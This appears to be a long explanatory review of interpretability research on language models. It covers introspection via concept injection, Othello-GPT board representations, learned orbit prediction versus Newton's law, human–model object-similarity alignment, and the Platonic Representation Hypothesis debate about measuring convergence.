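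Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of language models, accepts that models have a working memory for intermediate results and regards the J-space as an imperfect approximation to it. He and two colleagues repeated some of the tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Tests with words in several languages and with misspellings worked, and the naming test showed a weak effect. The arithmetic and poetry tests failed, perhaps because the model was less capable or the team made mistakes. On two-step facts, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the direction for "France" may change the answer simply because it resembles the direction for "Paris". This explanation is less likely for Claude, where swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer.

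### Planting a concept

Words can appear in the J-space without the model being able to tell that they are there. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) tested whether a model can notice a concept in its own activations. He computed the direction for a concept, added it to the model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed something before naming the concept, and then named it correctly. This excludes cases where the model learns of the concept by reading its own answer.

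Even at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in only about 20% of trials with a planted concept. In 100 trials without one, it never claimed to detect a concept. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, so the 20% is well above what guessing would produce.

*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami et al., 2025) reports the same 20% with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Performance fell sharply when the question was reworded or offered a choice of concepts. The model was better at judging how strong an injection was, choosing correctly among four levels up to 70% of the time, where chance is 25%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026) found that a Qwen model usually answered that nothing had happened, even when its middle layers contained a signal of the injection. When the model was given an accurate explanation of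 how such introspection might work, its detection rate rose from under 1% to about 40%, with hardly any more false alarms. Whether a model reports an internal state may therefore depend partly on the question and on how it was trained to describe itself.

Gurnee and colleagues report a higher success rate. When they injected a J-space direction into the user's message, the model named the corresponding concept in most trials. But they had already written the beginning of its reply, including the claim that it had detected a thought. Without any injection, the model's most likely continuation was "elephant". The experiment shows which representations the model uses to name a thought, but it can't show whether the model would have noticed one on its own.

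Another of Lindsey's tests comes closer to the invented explanations that psychologists find in people. He put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident, but when he also added the concept of bread to its earlier activations, it more often accepted the word as intended and gave a reason for it. The model's answer evidently depended on those earlier activations, since changing them changed the answer, but the reason was made up. In human experiments on "choice blindness", participants choose one of two photographed faces, the experimenter secretly hands them the other, and many then explain why they preferred the face they were handed.

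### Where the match with people holds

All these tests of planted concepts check whether a model can report contents, such as whether "bread" is active, rather than how it reached a conclusion. Nisbett and Wilson's distinction between results and processes applies here. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-space contained 21, then 42, then 49. A model that could read its J-space perfectly might report these intermediate results. But if it gets 21 the way Claude 3.5 Haiku gets 95, it might still be unable to report the rough estimate and the last digit that produced it. Dehaene and colleagues compare the addition case to people's mistaken accounts of their own actions, though they caution that researchers have not yet documented this gap well for the J-space.

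Models and people are therefore fairly similar in outline, since both can report some of the results they use in flexible reasoning and both give plausible accounts of processes they cannot observe. But human thought includes images and intended movements, while the J-space contains only what single tokens can name, which may be a limit of the method or of the models. People's memory of how they reached a judgement also fades in seconds, whereas a language model can still retrieve many of the activations it computed earlier in the conversation. Despite this better access to the evidence, the model still wrongly describes carrying digits when asked how it added two numbers.

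None of this establishes that a model has experiences. Workspace theory is about which information is available for use, and researchers disagree about whether availability is enough for experience. The models' own reports don't do much to settle the question. Removing the most active J-space contents made Claude describe its "experience" in flatter, more mechanical language, but its descriptions of other people's feelings changed in the same way. *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

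Kahneman and Klein's conditions may explain why people are so unreliable when they describe their own reasoning. Nobody could tell the shoppers at the time that position had influenced them, so they could not learn from the error. Language models ordinarily get no feedback on whether their explanations match their computation either, but researchers could provide it by changing activations in known ways and rewarding the models for reporting the changes accurately.

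## Models of Othello and of planetary orbits

Claude adds 36 and 59 correctly without using the method people learn at school. A network that learns to continue a sequence, such as the moves of a game or the positions of a planet, may likewise have learned just enough regularities to get the next item right, or it may have learned the process behind the sequence. Researchers have studied this in simple cases where they know the process exactly.

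### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A reader can therefore see from a list of moves which squares are full, but to know the colours she has to work through every capture in order.

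In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was one token (the four central squares start full). The network received neither the rules nor a board, and the tokens did not indicate which squares are neighbours. Because the moves were random, the best possible prediction was to give every legal next move equal probability.

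On new games, the move it ranked first was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that open with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate on unfamiliar sequences was only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer of the network, not much better than their 27 to 29% error rate on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer. On an untrained network, these probes were wrong at least 25% of the time, so their own computation alone does not explain their accuracy on the trained one.

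### Black and white, or mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Othello-GPT instead represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes trained on these labels reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, compared with 75.0% for black and white.

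Let *r* be 1 if the disc on a square is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black if *rt* = 1 and white if *rt* = −1. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, so it cannot multiply *r* by *t*. Even if the activations contain both values perfectly, only a nonlinear probe can recover the colour from them.

The network's coding suits its task because it lets the same rule for legal moves apply on every turn. Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers can miss a simple representation if they assume that a network uses human categories.

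### Changing one square

Both teams tested whether the network uses this board by changing it and watching the predicted moves. Li and colleagues illustrate the method by changing square E6 from white to black. Suppose it is Black's turn, with a black disc on E5, white discs on D6 and E6, and nothing on C6, F6 or E7. Black may play E7, which traps the white disc on E6 between two black discs, but not C6, because the line of white discs on D6 and E6 ends at an empty square.

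After the edit, E6 is black. Assuming no other line makes either move legal, E7 should lose its probability, because no white disc remains between E7 and E5 to trap. C6 should gain probability, because the white disc on D6 now lies between C6 and a black disc. To make such a change, Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "E6 is mine" to the activations at every layer. Li and colleagues had used a more complicated method, repeatedly adjusting the activations until the output of their nonlinear probe matched the new board.

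Both teams tested 1,000 edits. If the edited board had ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most likely moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. A network that kept E7 and left out C6 would make two errors. Nanda and colleagues measured an average of 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues got similar results, and their edits worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have memorised the right moves for those boards, so this is strong evidence that it uses the represented board as proposed.

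However, the network can also find correct moves without the complete board. From about the middle of the game, these moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. Most of the remaining empty squares are legal late in a game, so the network may find them by a shortcut. Editing the network's representation of the board still worked in these positions, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

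### A board computed by many local rules

The network must also work out the board from the moves. It could apply one general procedure for captures, or it could have learned thousands of local rules, each for particular squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes evidence for local rules that Lin and colleagues found in 2024. One unit becomes active when the opponent has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

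This is a heuristic because the condition does not guarantee a capture along that line. The move on A4 might have trapped discs in another direction and left B4 and C4 unchanged. Other units would then have to correct the mistake. The result is a "bag of heuristics", like the one Nikankin and colleagues described for arithmetic.

Singh and colleagues searched for these rules automatically. For each unit, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 units. One example pattern is a diagonal of three squares where the first is empty, the second holds an opponent's disc and the third the player's own, which makes the first square a legal move.

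To test whether the network uses these units, they chose a pattern for each square, switched off the units that respond to it, and measured the probability of moving there. The probability fell by an average of 0.057 when that pattern made the move legal, and by 0.031 when a different pattern did. The difference suggests the units do roughly what their trees describe. But the effect was far from complete, and more than half the units in the layer did not fit a short rule well. The network may also have a more general procedure that this method cannot detect.

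*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites the earlier analysis as evidence of heuristics instead of a coherent world model. Heuristics are compatible with such a model, because the local rules explain how the network works out the state of the board, while the editing experiments show that it represents the board and uses that representation. A person following a game from a list of moves might also update the board one line at a time. The distinction matters more for reliability because local rules can fail on cases they don't cover, as in arithmetic.

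### Other language models and other rules

Othello-GPT is a small network with one design, so its results might not hold more widely. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, on the same kinds of games. When trained on all the random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When trained on 2 million games, the models still did so 7.6% to 16.6% of the time. Models pretrained on ordinary text usually did no better than those trained from scratch.

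The models did much worse when they had to produce two moves in a row, with error rates of 2.8 to 6.2%. Yuan and Søgaard attribute this to limited longer-term planning, but making two legal moves doesn't require much planning. A model that treated its own first move like any other move in the list should make mistakes only about twice as often as when producing one move.

Yuan and Søgaard also found that a linear mapping could often bring one model's activations close to another's. Similarity scores were mostly between 70 and 95%, which they take as strong evidence that all the models learned the board. But they compared models trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, those models predicted an illegal move between 24% and 38% of the time, so their activations may have been similar without representing the board accurately.

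The task is harder when the same list of moves can lead to two different boards. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on equal mixtures of Othello and a variant. In one variant, a player who traps a row of three discs flips only the outer two. A game can often be legal under both sets of rules for many moves, so the network has to allow for both. If the two games are equally likely, and the next player has 8 legal moves in the first and 10 in the second, the network should give a move that is legal in both a probability of ½ × ⅛ + ½ × ⅒, or about 0.11. It should give a move legal only in the first about 0.06.

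The network represented the board in much the same way for both games. Editing the board in one game worked almost as well with a probe direction from the other game as with its own. Where the two games' rules implied different discs, a small group of components in layers 4 and 5 helped determine which rules the network applied. Moves legal only in ordinary Othello normally received 0.48 of the probability the network gave to moves legal in just one of the games. Chawla and colleagues could raise this share to 0.68 or lower it to 0.01 by pushing these components in one direction or the other.

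In another variant, players remove trapped discs from the board. Of 20 million random games of this variant, only about 19 would still be legal in ordinary Othello after ten moves. When a sequence of moves was legal in both games, a probe could read the ordinary board from the network with about 99% accuracy, but the variant's board with only about 67%. The network evidently kept track of two boards only where training often rewarded doing so.

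### Testing what a network learns next

All these experiments look for a board in a network that has finished training. Vafa and colleagues instead test what a network learns from a few new examples, since someone who understands a process should be able to use that understanding in a new task. They call their test an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others. Unlike a linear probe, the test doesn't read activations.

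For Othello, the test works as follows. The researchers give every board a random label, 0 or 1. They train the network briefly on 100 move lists, each with the label of the board it leads to, and then ask it to label new lists. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels. If the network generalises by the board, two lists that lead to the same board should get the same label. Lists that lead to different boards should not consistently get the same one. This gives two scores:

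*R* = P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) when φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′)),

*D* = P(*m*(*x*) ≠ *m*(*x*′) when φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′)),

where φ(*x*) is the board that the list *x* leads to and *m*(*x*) is the label the network predicts. The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

A network of the same type as Othello-GPT scored 0.70 for *R* and 0.62 for *D*. A network that learned the labels from scratch scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not helped. Different boards were more likely to get the same label if they allowed the same legal moves. In a related test, networks that learned to report the whole board often got some squares wrong but still gave a board with the right legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks recover "enough of" the board to predict the next move.

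This conflicts less than it seems to with the 99.6% accuracy of Nanda's probes. If the probes classify each of the 64 squares correctly 99.6% of the time and their errors are independent, they get the whole board right only about 77% of the time.

The labelling test is also severe, because a network could score badly on *D* even with a perfect representation of the board. All the lists used the same ten opening moves in different orders, so many of the boards had most of their squares in common. A network that represents a board square by square will have similar activations for such boards and tend to give them the same label. The same paper contains evidence that learning to predict moves does help with more natural tasks. In learning to identify which colour had more discs, a network already trained on moves reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one with no earlier training.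 Vafa and colleagues place more emphasis on the finding that, across five types of network, those with better scores on the inductive bias probe also did better on such tasks.

### Accurate orbits and the wrong force

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and turned each into a list of positions at regular intervals. They trained a network to predict the next position. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of predicting that each planet stays where it is.

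In Newton's theory, the force between a planet and its star is

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. To find out whether the network would generalise in line with this law, the researchers trained it further to predict forces. For our own solar system, they gave it the correct force at 1% of the points on the planets' paths. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

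They also trained it on forces from about 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on others. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that best described the network's predictions. It returned a different formula for each of five samples of test systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

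For comparison, a simple method received the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force from the two most similar examples. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples. The method was not given the law either, so its success shows how much easier the problem becomes with the right description of the planets.

### Why good predictions don't require the right law

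A planet's path can be predictable without any reference to force. Take a planet on a circular orbit around a star at the origin, and suppose it moves through the same angle *ω* between observations. Its next horizontal position is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = 2 cos(*ω*) *x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁,

and the same formula holds for its vertical position. If *ω* is 60°, then 2 cos(*ω*) = 1, and a planet that was at (1, 0) and is now at (0.5, 0.87) will next be at (−0.5, 0.87). An observer can work out cos(*ω*) from three earlier positions. The formula contains no masses and no force. It would work equally well if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, because a planet can move in a circle under any attraction towards the centre that depends only on distance. Newton's law becomes visible only when one compares orbits around the same star: a planet four times as far out takes eight times as long to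 go round.

Planets orbit in ellipses and move faster when they are closer to their star. Johannes Kepler described these patterns and used them to predict orbits decades before Newton explained them. The training data followed these patterns especially closely, because Vafa and colleagues ignored the pull between planets and computed each path by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at a given time. A network could perfectly learn the procedure that generated its data without representing any forces.

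The planets' masses varied by a factor of 10,000 and changed the force in proportion, but they had almost no effect on the paths. The network therefore had little chance to learn them from its original training, while the comparison method received them directly. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this disadvantage by including the correct force at two points on each test path in the further training. In the test on our solar system, they scaled the forces so that the planets' masses no longer mattered. The network's predictions were poor there too, so the masses don't explain the whole failure.

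The experiment shows that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law, but it gives little reason to think that the network had learned five other laws. Vafa and colleagues also say that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample of systems, but all five formulas came from the same trained network, tested on different random points. When predictions are inaccurate and follow no simple law, a search for a short formula can easily return a different one each time.

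People also predict motion without knowing the laws behind it. A child can catch a ball without knowing about gravitational force, and Kepler predicted the positions of planets without Newton's formula. This makes the network's failure less surprising and arguably similar to failures of human intuition, which often works for one task but not for a closely related one. But it doesn't show that the network has a deeper understanding that the test missed. Kepler's laws were a compact description that applied to every planet, and the experiment did not establish whether the network had learned anything so general.

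Larger language models have certainly read about Newton's law in training. Vafa and colleagues gave three models released in 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining positions were poor. Having read about a law is evidently not enough to recognise it in unlabelled numbers.

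### What "world model" means in each result

The results seem to contradict each other partly because researchers use the same term for different achievements:

| Work | What "world model" means | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues; Nanda and colleagues | A representation of the current board that the network uses to predict moves | Strong evidence from editing the board |
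| Yuan and Søgaard | A mapping of the world, ideally one that preserves its structure | Similar activations in different models |
| Chawla and colleagues | A representation from which one can reconstruct the current state | One shared board, with separate handling of conflicting rules |
| Vafa and colleagues | A set of states and a rule that assigns each input to one of them, which should guide new learning | Weak evidence in Othello, and a failure to generalise by Newtonian states |

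A mapping preserves structure if changes in the world correspond to changes in the representation. Playing a move and then representing the new board should give the same result as representing the old board and then updating that representation. Chawla and colleagues distinguish representing the current state from the stronger ability to simulate what happens next. A network could therefore represent the board in a usable way without being able to simulate a whole game, much as the chess network Leela looks a few moves ahead without doing a full search.

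Both Othello and simulated orbits are perfectly regular, so Kahneman and Klein's first condition holds. The feedback limits what the networks learn. Othello-GPT had to track most of the board to avoid illegal moves, and it learned to do so. The orbit network was corrected only on its predictions of position, which it could make without computing forces. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues in which a different kind of network recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data. Lemos and colleagues had built Newton's laws of motion into the network, so it could fit the observed paths only by finding the forces that would produce them.

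## Whether networks group things as people do, and as one another do

Researchers who study Othello or planetary orbits know the process behind the data, so they can check a network's representations against it. Everyday objects have no single correct grouping. A tomato, for example, resembles an apple in some ways and a tin of soup in others. Researchers can still test whether a network groups objects as people do, and whether separately trained networks group them alike. Some take agreement between networks as a sign that they are converging on how the world really is.

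### The odd-one-out task

*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes a collection of similarity judgements about 1,854 objects. Online workers saw photographs of three objects at a time and chose the one least like the other two. The third object supplies a context. If it is a table, a tomato and milk belong together as food, but if it is wine, the milk may belong with the wine. The objects can form about 1.06 billion triplets, of which the workers judged 1.45 million. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), the collection now holds 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people.

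To predict the remaining triplets, researchers derive a similarity space from the choices. Each object *i* gets a list of numbers *xᵢ*, none of them negative, and the similarity of two objects is the sum of products *xᵢ*·*xⱼ*. The probability that people pair *i* with *j* and leave out *k* is then

exp(*xᵢ*·*xⱼ*) / [exp(*xᵢ*·*xⱼ*) + exp(*xᵢ*·*xₖ*) + exp(*xⱼ*·*xₖ*)].

A program adjusts the lists to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. As in a sparse autoencoder, a penalty keeps most of the numbers at zero.

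Suppose there are only two dimensions, food and drink, and the lists are (2, 0) for the tomato, (1, 2) for milk, (1, 2) for wine and (0, 0) for the table. The tomato and milk have a similarity of 2, while the table has a similarity of 0 to both, so the tomato and milk form the pair with a probability of 79%. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have a similarity of 5 and form the pair with a probability of 91%. Milk's most likely partner therefore changes even though the lists stay the same. Researchers don't choose the dimensions of a real similarity space in advance, but name each one afterwards by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

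People often disagree about a triplet, so even a perfect method could predict only about two-thirds of individual choices. Guessing gets one-third right.

### How closely models match people

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave models the same task and collected 4.7 million judgements, as many as the human collection contains. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) identify the models as ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which can also process pictures. The models' choices produced similarity spaces with 66 dimensions. Many of these dimensions were easy to interpret, including categories such as "animal-related" and visual features such as "fine-grained pattern". Objects formed clusters similar to those in the human space, though Du and colleagues stress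 that the two spaces are not identical. Xinhua (2025) reports that models trained on pictures as well as text made more human-like choices.

The models' spaces also matched patterns of brain activity in four regions, of which one responds strongly to faces, one to bodies and two to places. This is limited evidence for a shared process, because any description that separates faces, bodies and places will match these regions to some extent, however the model arrived at it.

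Du's models gave their choices as answers, but researchers can test a network's internal organisation more directly by computing the choice from its activations. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* treats the network as choosing the pair whose activations in the second-to-last layer, multiplied unit by unit and summed, give the largest total.

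Networks' internal representations tend to match human judgements only partially. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that 162 trained vision models predicted 43.8% of human choices on average, about a third of the way from guessing to the best possible score. Untrained networks predicted 35.2%. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that the representations of the language model Llama 3 70B also fell short of the best possible score and differed from people's judgements on visual dimensions.

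Part of the gap exists because ordinary training gives networks no feedback on whether their groupings match people's. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, researchers trained a vision model on the human choices, and it scored 61.7%. They then used it to teach other vision models, whose scores rose by 21% to 74% of their original values.

Knowing which objects go together is also different from knowing what can be done with them. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* reports that early language models, including GPT-4, were almost as good as people at choosing the object that usually goes with another, such as a ruler with a compass. They did less well than people when they had to pick an unusual object that would do the job. GPT-4 scored 83.3% on the first task and 75.9% on the second.

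### What models learn about smell and movement from text

People know a flower partly by its scent and the feel of its petals. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this knowledge a model can learn from text, using people's ratings of about 4,400 words on 18 scales. Seven scales measured qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how exciting a word is or how large a thing it names. Six measured how much people experience what the word names through each sense, including sensations inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it by using a part of the body, such as the hands or the torso.

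Four models rated the same words. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on pictures. For each scale, Xu and colleagues compared a model's agreement with individual people to the agreement between one person and another. These are the numbers of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less:

| Scales | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | GPT-4 | Gemini |
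|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to sense or movement (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Senses (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The text-only models never matched people on the senses or on movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that the gap on movement may exist because people seldom write about the movements they make with objects, or because learning about movement depends more on having a body.

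They also looked at whether training on pictures helps. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales that are closely related to vision in people's ratings, such as how easily one can imagine a thing. How closely a scale was related to vision explained about 70% of the variation in improvement between scales, but only 26% for Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Pictures can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also improved on taste, and people's ratings for taste and vision are almost uncorrelated. GPT-3.5's agreement with people on taste was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with one another, while GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. Gemini had trained on pictures and still fell short on every sensory scale. The newer models also differed from the older ones in many ways besides pictures, and all four are now several generations old.

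### The objection that the resemblance is borrowed

One could object that models trained on human text will inevitably resemble people. People write about lemons and limes in similar ways because they find them similar, and a network that predicts the text will pick up the similarity. Xu and colleagues asked the models how exciting "human beings think" each word is, so a model could do well by knowing what people say, even if its own representations are organised differently.

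The objection is right that much of the resemblance comes from language. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compared vision networks with the same design, training pictures and random starting weights. Some learned to name categories, while others learned to predict the numbers a language model assigns to a description of the picture. The second group fitted people's similarity judgements better. Language evidently supplied human-like structure, although category labels may also have been a poor alternative, since they mark a dog as different from a wolf and from a lorry without indicating that the wolf is closer.

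However, training on human text does not guarantee a resemblance to people, and some resemblance arises without it. The text-only models were trained on a great deal of writing about walking and grasping, yet their ratings of these experiences differed from people's. Ramidi and Scharp also describe a study by Cichy and colleagues, who compared people's brain activity with recordings from macaque monkeys for the same 92 pictures of objects. Pictures that produced similar activity in people also tended to produce similar activity in the monkeys, which cannot read. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* reports that trained vision networks predict activity in a macaque's object-recognition area with an average correlation of 0.355, compared with 0.162 for untrained ones. Some of the shared structure must therefore come from the pictures or the objects in them.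 People still influence the pictures, since they decide what to photograph and how to frame it.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a bolder explanation for such resemblances, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the models learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's idea that what we perceive is an imperfect copy of something more real. A photograph of a dog on a beach and the sentence "a dog runs along the beach" would be two imperfect copies of the same scene. Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. The better the language model, the more its representations agreed with those of the vision models.

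Two networks may have activations of different lengths, and the tenth number in one doesn't correspond to the tenth number in the other. Researchers therefore compare relations between items, such as whether a cat is closer to a dog than to a lorry in both networks. These relations can carry enough information to match pictures with words. Ramidi and Scharp report that Schnaus and colleagues did this without any examples of which picture went with which word. In a small test with ten categories, they matched all ten correctly at best. In a larger test, they classified 51.1% of pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10%.

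The commonest measure in this debate is **mutual nearest-neighbour overlap**. Let *N*_A(*x*) be the set of the *k* items closest to *x* in model A, and *N*_B(*x*) the same for model B. The overlap is the average over all items of

|*N*_A(*x*) ∩ *N*_B(*x*)| / *k*.

If *k* is 10 and two models share three of a lemon's ten nearest neighbours, the lemon scores 0.3. If models A and B are unrelated, each of the lemon's neighbours in A has a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of also being a neighbour in B, where *n* is the number of items. With 1,000 items and *k* = 10, the expected score for unrelated models is therefore 10/999, or about 0.01.

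**Centred kernel alignment** (CKA) compares all the similarities at once. For each model, researchers subtract the average activation from every item's activation and make a table *K* of the similarities between all pairs of items. They then compute

CKA = ⟨*K*_A, *K*_B⟩ / (‖*K*_A‖ ‖*K*_B‖),

where ⟨*K*_A, *K*_B⟩ multiplies each entry in one table by the matching entry in the other and adds up the products, and ‖*K*‖ is the square root of ⟨*K*, *K*⟩. The score is 1 if the tables differ only in scale.

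The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose each model represents six objects as positions on a line:

| | Cat | Dog | Hammer | Saw | Piano | Violin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Every object has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap for *k* = 1 is 1. But animals are closer to tools in one model and to musical instruments in the other, and CKA is only about 0.25.

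### How much of the agreement is chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger models can look more alike simply because they are larger. One reason is width, the number of values in an activation. When there are many more values than items, random activations are nearly at right angles to one another. Each item then resembles only itself in both models, so the two tables look alike even though the models have nothing in common. For pure noise, CKA is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*), where *d* is the width and *n* is the number of items. With 1,024 items, two noise models would score about 0.16 if they were 195 values wide, and about 0.89 if they were 8,192 wide. Real activations are much less random, but the bias goes in the same direction. Neighbour overlap is barely affected, because its chance level does not depend on width.

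Having more layers can also raise the reported similarity between models by chance. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, and two 40-layer models give 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores will usually be greater than the highest of 144.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, then computed the highest score again. Repeating this many times gave them a threshold *τ* that shuffled pairs exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

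max[(*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), 0],

where *s* is the original score. If *s* is 0.6 and *τ* is 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Their correction undermines the original paper less than one might think from the drop in CKA's correlation. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, point out that Huh and colleagues had themselves found only "a very weak trend" with CKA.

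Besides working at different scales, neighbour overlap and CKA differ in that only CKA depends on the numerical similarities between items. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two differences with a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores distances. The measure finds the shortest set of links that connects all the items in each model, then counts how many links the models share. After calibration, this overlap also grew with the models' ability. The trend weakened for both neighbours and links when the distances had to agree as well. The paper concludes that models converge on which things are related, locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

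In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues challenged both conclusions in *From Plato to Aristotle*. About 88% of the links that the models shared connected an item to its single nearest neighbour, so You's global measure mostly repeats a local one. They also found that Gröger's calibration can remove a real trend. Suppose one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.60 with a chance level of 0.20, and another has 0.58 with a chance level of 0.50. Calibrating the maximum compares the highest score, 0.60, with the highest chance level, 0.50, although they come from different pairs, and gives 0.20. Calibrating the first pair against its own chance level gives 0.50. If larger models have more layers with high chance levels, the calibrated maximum can fall as the models grow, even if their agreement doesn't.

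In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues used a fixed layer, either in the middle of the network or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its original direction. They claim only that Gröger's result leaves the question of global convergence open, not that their own result proves convergence. That seems right, because the answer depends on which layer is chosen, and the hypothesis doesn't specify one.

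The growth in neighbour overlap has held up in all these tests, but it is smaller than talk of convergence suggests. In the original study the highest overlap between vision and language models was only about 0.16, so the models shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours. The score also depends on the number of items. The ten nearest of 1,000 pictures are the closest 1%, while the ten nearest of 100,000 are the closest 0.01%, so the larger set makes the test much finer. Shi and colleagues report that another team saw the overlap fall sharply on larger sets, and that it stays nearly stable if *k*, the number of neighbours compared, grows in proportion to the number of items.

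### Why untrained models can agree more

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. Pairs of trained models had an average similarity (CKA) of 0.612, while pairs of untrained models with random weights had 0.864. They conclude that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared design, and that training makes them less similar.

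These scores are uncalibrated, and the models produce thousands of values per activation for only 800 problems, so the number of values alone could account for much of the 0.864. It can't explain the neighbour overlap, which was also higher for untrained models (0.592 compared with 0.435, where chance would give less than 0.01). Untrained networks probably preserve superficial features of the text, such as its length or repeated words, and so represent the same problems as similar. If so, high agreement between two language models is poor evidence that they have learned the same thing about the world. These results don't refute Huh's hypothesis, which concerns what happens as trained models improve, including models that receive different kinds of data.

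Untrained networks also seem to share different dimensions from trained ones. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, dimensions shared by more trained networks better predicted activity in the macaque's object-recognition area, with a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.06 for untrained networks. However, the dimensions that untrained networks shared most widely also better predicted people's odd-one-out choices.

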